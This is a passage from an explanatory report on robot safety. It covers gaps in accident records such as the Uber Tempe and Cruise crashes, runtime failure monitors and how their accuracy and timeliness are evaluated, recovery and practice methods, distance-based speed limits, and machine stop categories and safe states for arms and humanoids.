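Only two of the 37 entries involved the test car hitting something. In one, it struck a bent post that stuck out into its lane. In the other, the operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and steered into a parked car. Anyone who judged Uber's software by these entries would have worried mainly about other drivers and had no reason to suspect that the software could not handle a pedestrian away from a crosswalk.

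### Why so much is missing

No general rule requires anyone to report robot accidents. US employers have to report severe worker injuries, and makers of automated cars have to report certain crashes. Makers of surgical robots have to report deaths and serious injuries to the Food and Drug Administration, but surgeons directly control most of these robots, so the reports mostly concern machines that don't act on their own. If a robot injures a visitor at a show or a child at home, the injury may fall outside all these rules.

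Even where reports exist, accidents involving robots are hard to find. The coding system for US work deaths had no separate category for robots, so Layne searched the descriptions for words such as "robot" and "driverless". Suresh and colleagues found 2,399 claims that matched their search terms but had to discard more than half after reading them. Searches also miss accidents if the report's writer called the robot a machine. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, from NIOSH, the US institute for research on workplace safety, notes that a standard classification would help identify and monitor cases.

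OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "robot" include a 2024 entry about a robot arm crushing a worker. Other entries, from 2022 and 2023, concern a worker who died while lubricating machine rollers and another who died of natural causes. Their one-line descriptions don't explain what part a robot played in either death.

Companies often control the most informative evidence, and the San Francisco crash shows how this can distort the record. On the night of the crash, Cruise's communications staff wrote in notes for reporters that the taxi "came to a complete stop immediately" after hitting the woman. They did not yet know that the taxi had then dragged her. The company's leaders knew by the next morning, but Cruise did not correct the public account.

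That day the company tried to inform regulators by playing them a video, without mentioning the dragging aloud. Poor internet connections probably kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing it clearly. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that Cruise had intended to mislead regulators, and attributed the failure to poor leadership and mistakes in judgment, among other causes. A database that relied on the first press statements would have listed a collision caused by another driver and left out the dragging, the one part of the accident in which the taxi's own decision made things worse.

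Investigators could correct the record because the taxi had stored its sensor data and California's suspension of Cruise's permit put the company under pressure to explain itself. These conditions are unusual. If a household robot breaks a glass and cuts someone's hand, there may be no investigator, the owner may not have access to the logs, and the family may remember only that the glass broke.

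Viral videos fill some of the gap, but they mostly show accidents that are public, sudden and funny. A video of a robot slowly pressing a hand against a sink probably won't reach millions of viewers, as one of a humanoid falling over in front of a crowd can. Videos also tend to begin shortly before the dramatic moment, so they often miss the first error, and they don't show what the software had detected.

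The biggest gap in the records is errors that did not hurt anyone. Deaths and injuries are only the cases in which every barrier failed, so without records of the other errors, nobody can test the predictions of cascade theory.

The Tempe crash was almost such an invisible event. Macrae reports that, by police investigators' calculations, Herzberg needed to walk only another 64 centimeters to clear the car. In that case, the software would have made the same misclassifications and the operator would still have been looking down, but the public would probably never have heard of the incident.

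Similar situations had probably come up before, because Uber's cars had driven that test route about 50,000 times and operators regularly encountered people crossing away from crosswalks. When an operator braked in time, there was no crash to report, even if the software had failed to recognize a pedestrian.

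## Detecting a failure in time to act

In Tempe, Uber's last safeguard was a person whose job was to watch the car. A household robot usually has nobody watching it, and its policy rarely checks whether its actions worked. Engineers can add a *runtime monitor*, a separate process that tracks the robot as it works and raises an alarm when failure seems likely.

Most monitors compute a score each time the policy predicts a new action chunk and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. They differ mainly in what the score measures.

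### Unfamiliar images

Some monitors score how much the current camera images differ from those in successful runs. A common algorithm for this is random network distillation:

1. Set up a small neural network with random weights and never train it. It turns any image into an arbitrary list of numbers.
2. Train another network to predict those numbers for images from successful runs.
3. While the robot works, feed each new image to both networks. The score is the distance between their outputs.

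The trained network predicts the numbers well on a familiar scene, so the score is low. Its prediction will probably be off on an image of a glass lying against a plate, which would raise the score.

A new tablecloth can also raise the score, even if the policy still succeeds. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) tested three detectors that compare images with those from successful runs. When simulated robots had to close boxes of unfamiliar sizes, all three detectors raised false alarms in every successful run.

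### Conflicting predictions

Agia and colleagues' monitor, Sentinel, has two parts. One, STAC, checks whether successive predictions conflict. Suppose a policy predicts a chunk of 16 movements and carries out eight before predicting the next chunk. The last eight movements of the old chunk then cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. If the old chunk takes the robot to the left of a glass and the new one takes it to the right, the robot may be about to hit the glass.

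Many policies choose at random between equally good options, so comparing just one action chunk from each prediction would cause false alarms. STAC instead samples a large batch of chunks at each prediction, measures how much consecutive batches differ over the timesteps they share, and adds up these differences over the run. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds a level that 95% of successful runs stay below.

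STAC classified 96% of the box-closing runs correctly. In other tests, where the robot mostly stalled or drifted off, STAC detected only 44% of failures, because a policy can fail while its predictions agree with each other, as when a robot smoothly moves an empty gripper to a plate. Sampling also takes time. *SAFE* (2025) reports that the model π0 takes about 1.5 times as long to produce ten chunks as to produce one.

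### A model that watches the video

Sentinel's other part sends a video of the run so far to a vision-language model, along with the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and the model judges whether the robot is failing. When GPT-4o got only a single image, it reported a failure in every successful box-closing run, but with video it correctly reported no failure in 91% of them. In the tests with stalling robots, adding the video check to STAC raised the share of failures caught from 44% to 93%. On a real robot that had to push a chair, Sentinel caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs.

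GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, so Agia and colleagues use it only for failures that don't need an immediate response. Newer models built for this purpose are much faster. Robometer estimates task progress from ten video frames in about half a second, which is still slow when a gripper is pressing on someone's hand.

### The policy's internal activity

While a policy computes an action chunk, its network produces thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. A *probe* is a small model trained to predict something from them. *SAFE* trains a probe to predict whether a run will fail, using only a label for whether each training run succeeded. Its central finding is that the activations of failing runs look similar across tasks, so the probe also works to some extent on tasks it was not trained on. Running the probe adds less than a millisecond of computation.

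*Progress Probes $P^2$* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses an even simpler probe, which learns only from successful demonstrations to estimate the fraction of the task that remains. If successful runs last μ seconds on average, that fraction should be about 1 − t/μ after t seconds. For a task that usually takes 20 seconds, about half should remain after 10. If the probe's estimate is still 0.8, the robot is well behind. A large enough lag triggers the alarm.

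A probe can detect only what shows up in the activity of the policy's network. On a real robot arm pouring coffee beans, the progress probe did worse than chance at telling good moments from bad ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that a few spilled beans take up too little of the image to change the network's activity much. The result is uncertain because there were only 20 runs and a version trained on other tasks did well on the same runs. But clear glass shards on a wet counter would pose the same problem. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns more generally that safeguards can fail together when they share a sensor or a model.

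### FIPER and its thresholds

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) combines two of these ideas in a monitor called FIPER. It uses random network distillation, applied to the policy's own encoding of the images, and the entropy of the predicted movements, which measures how widely a batch of sampled chunks scatters. The entropy is high when the samples point in all directions, but low when half pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, because each sample still belongs to a clear plan.

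FIPER adds up each signal over a short window so that a single odd image does not trigger an alarm. It raises an alarm only when both signals are above their thresholds, which it sets using only successful runs, 50 per task in simulation and 10 per task on real robots.

*Conformal prediction* can set the threshold for raising an alarm. In its simplest form, the threshold is the highest score recorded across n successful runs. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, each of the n + 1 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1/(n + 1). That is about 2% with 50 runs and 9% with ten. The guarantee does not cover missed failures, and it no longer holds when conditions change, for example when the robot moves to a different kitchen.

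Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated and two real tasks, sometimes with altered objects or starting positions. The table shows three versions, with alarm times given as shares of the maximum run length.

| Alarm rule | Failures caught | False alarms in successful runs | Average alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals, simple time-varying threshold | 92% | 35% | 30% |
| Both signals, conformal band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
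| Either signal, constant conformal threshold | 93% | 57% | 20% |

The main result, in the top row, is an accuracy of 78%, which averages the 92% of failures FIPER caught and the 65% of successes it did not flag. However, this version uses the simple time-varying threshold, the only one without a conformal guarantee. The conformal band has a guarantee, but its false alarm rate of 16% still exceeds the target of 1% to 10%, probably because the altered scenes differed from the calibration runs. Römer and colleagues also chose the threshold type and window length that worked best across these same tasks, so FIPER may do worse on new ones.

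### What a score of 0.972 means

Researchers often summarize a monitor's performance with the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on any threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which reduced the OpenVLA policy's successes from 57 to 17 in 100 simulated runs. They then trained a probe to recognize the last steps before a failure. Its AUROC was 0.972, meaning it ranked a step shortly before a failure above an earlier step about 97% of the time.

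The same probe had an *AUPRC* (area under the precision-recall curve) of only 0.352. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and the AUPRC is roughly the average precision as the threshold is lowered until the probe catches every bad example. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of bad examples, which is small here. Suppose 30 of 1,000 steps come shortly before a failure. A probe that flags 27 of them and 5% of the other 970 raises about 76 flags, and 36% of those are correct. Its AUROC can still be excellent, because a good step rarely scores higher than a bad one.

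When Mahato and Ren shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the AUROC fell to 0.689 and the AUPRC to 0.062. With unaltered images, the probe raised an average of 3.3 warnings per run. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 of those runs. Even the score of 0.972 is optimistic, because the test runs began from the same object positions as the training runs. Mahato and Ren therefore describe the result as separation in hindsight rather than prediction.

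An AUROC for whole runs can also mislead because of differences in run length. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) found that merely counting elapsed steps achieved a perfect AUROC of 1.000, because every failed run in their data lasted until the time limit while successful runs ended earlier. They also tested a monitor that tracked how long the hand had barely moved, and its AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637 when they used only the early part of each run.

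### 590 alarms for 95 dangerous runs

Even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms if danger is rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 runs turn dangerous, and a monitor catches 95% of those but also raises an alarm in 5% of the others:

- 100 runs are dangerous, and the monitor catches 95 of them.
- 9,900 runs are safe, and the monitor raises a false alarm in 495.
- Of the 590 alarms, 95 are real, or 16%.

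The false alarm rate would have to fall below 1% for half of the alarms to be real. This problem can be easy to miss in tests because they often use equal numbers of successful and failed runs, as Bhardwaj and colleagues did. In such a test, 95% of the same monitor's alarms would be real.

Whether 495 false alarms are too many depends on what an alarm costs. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated this for a robot that stops and starts over after every alarm. An alarm in a failing run saves the time the robot would have wasted. A false alarm costs a reset and a new attempt. If a share p of runs fail, the highest false alarm rate worth accepting is

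p/(1 − p) × (average saving per failed run) / (cost of a false alarm).

The calculation assumes that a reset uses as many resources as ten successful runs. In one test condition, 13.7% of runs failed, a ratio of 0.159 failed runs to each successful one. A perfect detector that recognized each failure at the first step would save about 0.23 resets per failure, and a false alarm would waste the equivalent of about 1.24 resets. The limit on the false-alarm rate is then 0.159 × 0.23/1.24, or about 3%. Across both main conditions, the limits for a perfect detector ranged from 2.0% to 3.3%.

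The real monitors fell far short of this. The monitor that tracked the hand's movement caught 88% of failures in that condition, but so late that it would have been worth using only with a false alarm rate of at most 1%. Its actual rate was 7.25%. A probe modeled on SAFE had a false alarm rate of 26.5%, although its threshold was meant to give 5%. In the two main conditions, no monitor was shown to do better than never intervening, though some did better in a condition where a third of the runs failed.

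The calculation includes only lost time, since none of the simulated failures hurt anyone. Preventing an injury is worth many resets. The example with 590 alarms has about five false alarms for each real one, so the monitor is worthwhile if stopping one dangerous run matters more than avoiding five unnecessary stops. This is easy to justify for a robot carrying boiling water, but it assumes that the alarms come in time and that the monitor detects danger. Most monitors were built to detect something other than danger.

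### Alarms that come too late

A monitor could be very accurate if it waited until the end of every run, but it would be useless for preventing anything. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how many failures several monitors had caught by different points in a simulated run, with thresholds that allowed 5% false alarms:

| | 25% of the run | 50% | 75% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
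| SAFE, without memory | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE, with memory | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |

The version of SAFE that caught the most failures by the end was the slowest at the halfway point, so choosing a monitor by its final accuracy could mean choosing the one that warns last.

Whether an alarm comes in time depends on when the failure can no longer be prevented, rather than on the share of the run that has passed. An alarm halfway through leaves time to act if the glass breaks at the end, but not if it broke in the first second. *PREFAIL* (Shangguan, Chitale et al., 2026) measured this deadline with a robot arm that carried an object on a flat tray at top speed. Whenever the object fell off, the researchers replayed the run and pressed the emergency stop at different moments to find the last one at which stopping still prevented the fall.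 The robot's slack runs out at that moment, so any later alarm counted as an error, even if the object did fall.

Shangguan and colleagues' monitor tracks how the object moves relative to the tray. On real runs, up to 94% of its alarms were correct and in time. Ten versions of novelty detection raised an alarm in every run, including the successful ones. The comparison favors Shangguan and colleagues' monitor because it was trained on this exact kind of failure, but it still shows how much a monitor can gain from measuring the physical process that leads to the accident.

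In ordinary manipulation tasks, the deadline for acting often comes early. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restarted a policy from saved points in 66 failed runs. In 52 of them, the policy had less than an even chance of finishing the task by simply continuing, whichever saved point it started from. In the other 14, the last point with at least an even chance typically came at step 44 of 220, whereas the monitor that tracked the hand's movement raised its alarms at step 133 on average. The deadline also depends on what the robot can do in response to an alarm.

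A monitor can gain time by judging movements before the robot makes them. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trains one network to estimate risk from images and another to predict how the first network's compressed description of the scene will change if the robot carries out the proposed chunk of actions. The monitor then rates the risk of both the current scene and the predicted one. In tests with OpenVLA, its first alarm in failed runs came 33% of the way through on average, compared with 81% for FIPER, counting missed failures as 100%. FIPER was somewhat more accurate, at 81% against 77%. Its alarms also came much later here than in its own paper, so a monitor's warning time may not carry over to a different policy.

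### Failed tasks and dangerous ones

Nearly all of these monitors predict whether the robot will fail its task, mainly because task-failure labels are easy to collect. A simulator can automatically record whether the plate reached the sink, and one label per run is enough to train SAFE. To label danger, someone has to record contact forces, distances to people and what the gripper is holding. Dangerous runs are also rare, and nobody can collect thousands of them with real people present.

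Training labels determine what a monitor learns. ReAP's training target rises steadily from 0 to 1 over every failed run and stays at 0 in every successful one. A robot that fails to fold a shirt therefore counts as increasingly risky, while one that breaks a glass but still delivers the plate counts as safe. Monitors trained only on successful runs have a similar problem, because they treat whatever happens in those runs as normal.

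Luo and colleagues found that most successful runs in SafeStage's deliberately risky scenes were unsafe. With a general safety reminder, 87% of successful runs were unsafe in scenes where the danger was present from the start, and 82% in scenes where the danger came from how the robot left things at the end. A monitor that tracks only progress would have no basis for raising an alarm in these successful but unsafe runs.

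A monitor that detects most task failures can still miss many dangerous runs. Suppose, hypothetically, that 2,000 of 10,000 runs fail, 100 are dangerous, and half of the dangerous runs complete the task. A monitor that catches 95% of failed runs and raises an alarm in 5% of successful ones would produce 2,300 alarms. Only about 50 of those would be for dangerous runs, and the monitor would miss the other 50 or so dangerous runs.

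Danger can also be too brief for these monitors to detect. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) describes a successful run in which the contact force spiked and dropped within a single control step. A monitor that computes one score per action chunk could easily miss that spike, but a continuous force sensor would not.

Predicting danger probably requires different signals. For robots that navigate through buildings, Pham found that the distances to nearby surfaces and the robot's recent movements predicted collisions better than signals from the policy did. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) describes a monitor for robots that work alongside people. The monitor rates the current risk directly from the state of the shared workspace, then picks the least restrictive response that a set of safety rules permits. A formal proof covers this decision procedure but not the sensors, so the monitor would not account for a person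 the sensors miss.

### Checking the result after each contact

A simpler approach is to check at specific moments whether an action has worked. For example, after the gripper closes, a sensor can often measure directly whether it is holding anything.

*FoRe* (2026) uses a force reading to detect when an object has slipped out of the gripper. If the force disappears while the gripper is still commanded to hold, the robot switches to a separate policy for retrying. The robot must also check the command because the force disappears when it puts an object down on purpose. A camera can also show whether the gripper is holding anything. *Sim2Real Transfer for Vision-Based Grasp Verification* (2025) uses one network to find the gripper in the image and another to decide whether it is empty, so that the rest of the scene does not interfere with the decision.

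Such checks can also keep false entries out of a planner's log. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026) tests how well language models control robot arms. One of its rules is that the robot should check a grasp by how the object responds when the arm moves, because neither a command to close the gripper nor a completed arm movement proves that the grasp worked. *AGM* (2026) builds this check into its record of completed steps. It checks that the load remains while the hand rises three centimeters and that points in the camera image show matching movement. The plan does not advance until the pick passes.

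Touch can reveal a bad grasp even earlier. In *When Does Touch Matter?* (2026), a robot hand picked objects out of clutter. With vision alone, it often detected a poor grasp only when the lift failed, then tried again. With force and touch sensors, it detected weak or uneven contact and adjusted its grip before lifting. Its successful attempts were faster on average than with vision alone in all five test conditions.

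The base-rate problem affects outcome checks less because failed grasps are common. If 100 of 1,000 grasps fail, a check that catches 95% of the failures and wrongly rejects 5% of the good grasps raises 140 alarms, 68% of which are correct. After a false alarm, the robot may only need to look or grasp again. The rule that reopened a wrongly closed gripper in the BEHAVIOR Challenge was an even cruder check of this kind.

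The evidence so far covers grasping and task completion, not injuries, and a check can detect only the problems its designer anticipated. In the kitchen, the gripper has closed on the plate with the glass wedged against it, so a sensor would correctly indicate that the gripper is holding something. To catch the error, the robot would also have to compare the plate's surroundings before and after contact, as *LLM4Robot-Bench* recommends, and notice before lifting the plate that the glass has moved.

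## Recovering, limiting the motion, or stopping

Suppose that, before lifting the plate, the kitchen robot notices that the glass has moved. It can try to recover by setting the glass aside, continue under limits that keep it slow and clear of obstacles, or stop. Any of these can prevent harm, but a badly chosen response can injure someone when the original error would only have caused a spill.

### Generating mistakes and repairs

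Demonstrations contain few mistakes, and people have time to demonstrate only so many repairs. Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *FailSafe*, had a simulator produce both. Their tasks were to pick up, push and stack cubes. A conventional motion planner, which could already complete the tasks, moved the arm through a series of poses, and the team generated data in three steps:

1. Shift one pose by up to 10 centimeters, turn it by up to one radian (57 degrees), or freeze the arm for a while. Keep the run if the task then fails.
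2. Pick a point on the faulty path and a point on the correct one. The difference between the two poses is a candidate repair.
3. Replay the run, but send the arm to the faulty point, apply the repair and continue the task. Keep the repair only if the task now succeeds.

This produced about 131,000 pairs of failures and repairs. A vision-language model with seven billion parameters was trained on these pairs and on 56,000 examples in which nothing went wrong. Every ten steps, the model takes over from the policy, checks whether something is going wrong, corrects the arm's pose if so, and hands back control.

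With this assistant, the success rate across the three tasks rose from 15% to 37% for OpenVLA, from 79% to 83% for π0-FAST, and from 91% to 99% for OpenVLA-OFT. Each rate comes from 75 runs, so the gain for π0-FAST is three runs. The assistant also helped with two objects absent from its training data, a sphere and a charger, and with a different robot arm.

The model correctly judged whether a failure had occurred in 91% of test examples, compared with 70% for GPT-4o. About 76% of these examples were failures, so a model that labeled every example a failure would have scored higher than GPT-4o. In a kitchen, most moments involve no failure, and a false alarm from this assistant causes an unnecessary movement rather than a pause.

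Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their method corrects errors in the robot's movements but not errors involving objects. Each correction returns the arm to the path that would have worked if nothing had gone wrong. In the kitchen, that path leads to the plate, but the glass is now lying in the way.

### Practice on the real robot

A robot can also learn from its own attempts. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe how Physical Intelligence does this with a method called RECAP:

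1. The robot attempts a task many times. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes takes the controls to correct a mistake.
2. A separate network, the *value function*, learns from these attempts to predict how many steps remain until success. Failed attempts count as very long ones.
3. The value function grades each action by whether it brought success closer. If it predicted 100 more steps and, 50 steps later, predicts 40, the robot has gained 10 steps. If it then predicts 200, perhaps because a cup has tipped over, the robot has lost 150.
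4. The policy trains on all the data, good and bad, with a label for whether each action's grade was above a threshold. Human corrections always get the good label. In use, the prompt asks for good actions.

Like DAgger, the method collects data in situations the policy itself gets into. But Amin and colleagues doubt that corrections alone are enough, because taking over disrupts the run, even experts correct inconsistently, and corrections can't improve subtle qualities such as overall speed.

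The full method more than doubled successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model trained only on demonstrations of the task. The robot once made espresso for 13 hours straight. In a narrower test, the team targeted a single mistake, folding a shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, without human corrections, the robot folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time.

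These gains are much larger than the few percentage points that recovery demonstrations added in LIBERO-Recover. One likely reason is that the robot practiced on its own mistakes in the same task it was tested on. But the success rates don't show whether the failure rate halved because the robot recovers more often or because it makes fewer errors to begin with.

The grades also measure only time and success. An action that saves five steps by shoving a cup out of the way gets a good grade, unless the person marking the attempts counts that attempt as a failure. For espresso, the team did count spilled coffee and a dropped filter holder as failures, so a careful definition of success can make training account for some kinds of damage. People still have to label attempts and reset the scene. The robot also has to make mistakes to learn from them, which is much less acceptable when it handles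 glasses next to a person than when it handles shirts or cardboard boxes.

Later work has reduced the practice needed. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) leave the large model unchanged and train a small network to adjust its action chunks, with a penalty for large changes. A few hours of practice or less raised the success rate on a difficult screw-insertion task from 20% to 65%. π0.7 learned partly from data collected by such specialized policies, and Ai and colleagues report that it matches them at making espresso without extra training for the task. Since October 2026, Physical Intelligence has let other developers fine-tune its models on data from their own robots.

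### When a repair makes things worse

A recovery attempt adds movement to a scene that the robot has already misjudged. If the gripper lets go of the plate, the glass may roll off the counter. A recovery can also look successful but leave a hazard, such as a cracked glass standing upright.

Whether to try depends on what the alternative costs. Suppose that stopping and calling a person costs H, mostly in time. A recovery attempt succeeds with probability s, which saves H, and makes the scene worse with probability w, which adds a cost of C. Otherwise it changes nothing, and the robot calls the person anyway. The attempt is worthwhile if

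s·H > w·C.

With s = 0.3 and w = 0.05, the figures used earlier for a bowl that is still in place, the robot should try as long as the added damage is less than six times as bad as calling someone. Pushing a bowl a few centimeters further away easily meets that condition, but a glass that might break in someone's hand does not, even if the attempt would usually succeed.

### A speed limit that depends on distance

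A *constraint layer* is software between the policy and the motors that alters or blocks movements that break set limits. Many constraint layers use a *control barrier function*, a quantity h that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. In one dimension, h can be the gap between the gripper and an obstacle, minus a safety margin. The layer then requires that

v ≤ α·h,

where v is the speed of approach and α is a constant. With α = 10 per second, the gripper may approach at up to 1 meter per second when the gap is 10 centimeters, 0.5 at 5 centimeters, and 0.1 at 1 centimeter. At the boundary the permitted speed is zero. Even if the policy always pushes for the maximum, the gap only shrinks by the factor e^(−αt) and never quite closes.

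In three dimensions, the layer chooses the permitted movement closest to the policy's output. The gripper can still slide past an obstacle at full speed, because the layer limits only the part of its motion toward the obstacle. If no limit applies, the layer leaves the policy's movement unchanged.

This simple version assumes the arm can change speed instantly. Following the limit exactly requires a deceleration of α·v, or 5 meters per second squared at 0.5 meters per second, and a heavy arm holding a full pot may not be able to slow down that quickly. The rule also has to account for the obstacle's motion. At a gap of 3 centimeters, the gap may close at no more than 0.3 meters per second, so if a hand approaches at 0.5 meters per second, the gripper has to back away at at least 0.2 meters per second.

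### SafeLIBERO

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds such a layer, called AEGIS, to an existing VLA without retraining it. A vision-language model uses the scene and the instruction to identify the object most likely to get in the way. A detector and depth cameras locate that object, and the software encloses it in the smallest ellipsoid that fits. A second ellipsoid represents the gripper. The layer keeps the two ellipsoids apart and takes about a third of a millisecond per step, so it barely slows the robot.

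To test it, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO, which adds obstacles to 16 LIBERO tasks, either near the target object or directly in the arm's path. The benchmark has 32 scenarios with 50 runs each. A collision does not end the run, so the benchmark scores avoidance and task success separately.

*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) corrects the robot's movements while the policy is still generating them. The policy, π0.5, starts with random noise and refines it over ten rounds into an action chunk of ten movements, a process called flow matching. After each round, the method calculates where the gripper would go. If any movement would bring it too close to an obstacle too quickly, the method makes the smallest change to the chunk that fixes this. The next round then adapts the rest of the chunk to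 the change. AEGIS, by contrast, corrects one finished movement at a time, often at the last moment.

The table compares them in the setting where the layer controls the gripper's position but not its rotation.

| | Runs without collision | Task success | Task success on long tasks | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 18.7% | 50.9% | 35.8% | 278 |
| With AEGIS | 77.9% | 68.1% | 43.8% | 262 |
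| With constrained flow matching | 82.8% | 81.6% | 76.8% | 300 |

Avoiding collisions also helped the robot finish its tasks. Hu and colleagues observed that without the layer, the robot often knocked over an obstacle, which then hid the object the robot was supposed to pick up. This is direct evidence that preventing an initial error can prevent later ones.

But the layer can also cause problems. To avoid an obstacle, it may lift the arm higher than in nearly all of the policy's training data. Hu and colleagues found that the policy could then behave erratically and fail to return to its goal, which they call *safety-induced distribution shift*. When AEGIS also controlled rotation, success on the long tasks was 46.3%, compared with 54.3% without the layer. English and colleagues' gain on long tasks suggests that letting the policy adapt to each correction reduces the problem.

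English and colleagues' lead over AEGIS is less certain than the table suggests. They took the obstacles' positions from the simulator, which no real robot can do, whereas AEGIS had to estimate them from images. Hu and colleagues attribute most of AEGIS's remaining collisions to perception. English and colleagues' runs also had more time, which can turn a failure into a success. In one scenario their runs averaged 484 steps, while Hu and colleagues ended comparable runs after 300.

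17% of runs still ended in a collision, even though the software knew where every obstacle was. English and colleagues point out that their constraints cover only the gripper, so the robot's elbow can still hit something, and that simplified shapes can underestimate how much room the robot needs.

### After the glass has moved

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will never hit the obstacle if the software has identified the obstacle correctly and the ellipsoids fully enclose both the obstacle and the gripper. A knocked object can break these conditions.

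If the layer still uses the glass's old position, it keeps the gripper away from an empty patch of counter and lets it drive into the place where the glass now lies. The person's hand may have no protection, because AEGIS tracks only one obstacle. Once the gripper lifts the plate, the plate and the wedged glass stick out beyond the ellipsoid that represents the gripper. The layer could then let them swing into someone while still calculating a safe distance.

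Even with a correct map, any grasp near the glass violates the margin because the glass is touching the plate. The layer would hold the gripper a short distance away while the policy keeps directing it toward the plate. That is safer than grasping, but the robot is stuck until something else changes the plan.

One remedy is to subtract the uncertainty about an object's position from the estimated distance to it. If the gripper is 10 centimeters from where the glass should be, but the glass could have rolled 8 centimeters, the distance used is 2 centimeters, and the speed limit drops from 1 meter per second to 0.2. If the glass could have rolled 15 centimeters, the result is negative and the arm must back away, possibly into something behind it. The robot still has to detect that its map is out of date.

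Simple limits on speed and motor force don't depend on the robot's map, so they still work when every stored position is wrong. They can't keep a gripper from touching a glass, but they limit how hard it pushes.

### Three ways to stop a machine

The electrical safety standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three stop categories:

| Category | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power at once, and brakes or friction end the movement |
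| 1 | The motors slow the machine under control, then lose power |
| 2 | The motors slow the machine and keep holding it in position, with the power still on |

A category 0 stop suits most arms that are bolted down. The joints usually have brakes that springs close when the power fails, so the switch is the only part of the control system that has to work, and the arm stops even if its software has crashed.

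A robot arm can still cause harm after it stops. If the gripper has pinned someone's hand against the sink, the brakes may keep it pinned. A gripper that holds objects by suction or magnetism may drop its load when it loses power. An arm that stops while holding a pot of boiling water over someone leaves the pot there. If the robot was cooking, stopping it also leaves the stove on.

Even a controlled stop involves a trade-off if the load is liquid. An arm moving at 0.5 meters per second travels another 6 centimeters if it brakes at 2 meters per second squared, or 2.5 centimeters if it brakes at 5 meters per second squared. But under steady braking, the harder stop tilts the liquid's surface by about 27 degrees instead of 11. If the arm is carrying a pot of hot water, the harder stop can keep the pot from hitting a person's hand, but the water may spill and scald them.

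Cutting the power to a balancing humanoid makes it fall, so the power has to stay on. If the fault is in the balance controller itself, no stop category helps.

According to Agility Robotics' own account in *Built for the Real World*, the third generation of its two-legged warehouse robot, Digit, had only a remote emergency stop for functional safety, so a person had to notice the problem and press a button. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* lists later additions, including a category 1 stop and a safety controller that meets performance level d, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. This level rates how reliably the safety function works on demand, not whether stopping is the right response at that moment. When the company added these features, existing standards covered stationary robots but not ones that have to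 balance, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

A vehicle can stop without falling over, but if it stops in a traffic lane, another car may hit it. Pulling over first can reduce that risk, but even a maneuver meant to reach safety needs a check that the way is clear. In the Cruise crash, the rule to pull over made a stopped taxi drive on with a woman underneath it.

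### Crouching, falling and backing away

A *safe state* is a condition in which a particular robot can remain without endangering anyone. A bolted arm with an empty gripper can often reach one by stopping where it is. A humanoid usually has to keep moving until it reaches a stable posture, because it may fall if it stops mid-step.

In September 2026, Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid robot designed to work close to people (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026). The robot monitors its surroundings for people and moves out of the way, stops or sits down when it detects them (Tangermann, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, 2026). In a promotional video, it drops to its knees when someone comes around a corner. Pras Velagapudi, the company's technology chief, said the response depends on what kind of human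 presence the robot detects.

Sitting down first makes cutting a robot's power much less dangerous because the robot has less far to fall. The 60-kilogram robot in the earlier example releases about 410 joules if it falls from standing height, but about 90 joules if its center of mass is already low and can drop only another 15 centimeters. An executive interviewed in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* describes a similar principle, in which a humanoid first recognizes a person and then powers off parts of itself.

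Sitting takes time, though. If it takes two seconds (an illustrative figure), a robot that first sees someone walking toward it from a meter away will still be moving when they reach it. The robot also needs good balance, a clear patch of floor, and somewhere to put anything it is carrying, which for Digit 5 could weigh about 23 kilograms. A promotional video of a robot in good working order is weak evidence of how one would behave after slipping in a puddle.

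A humanoid that can no longer keep its balance may still be able to control how it falls. It can bend its knees to lower its center of mass, twist away from a bystander, and then let its joints give way to land less stiffly. A lean that doubles every 0.2 seconds grows from 2 to about 32 degrees in 0.8 seconds. That is enough time for a fast controller to make one movement, but hardly enough for a policy that needs half a second per action chunk.

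An arm can often retreat by retracing its last movements, since that space was free a moment ago. This works well after a missed grasp but is risky after a collision, because the knocked object may have rolled behind the gripper or be hanging from it.

### Choosing between them

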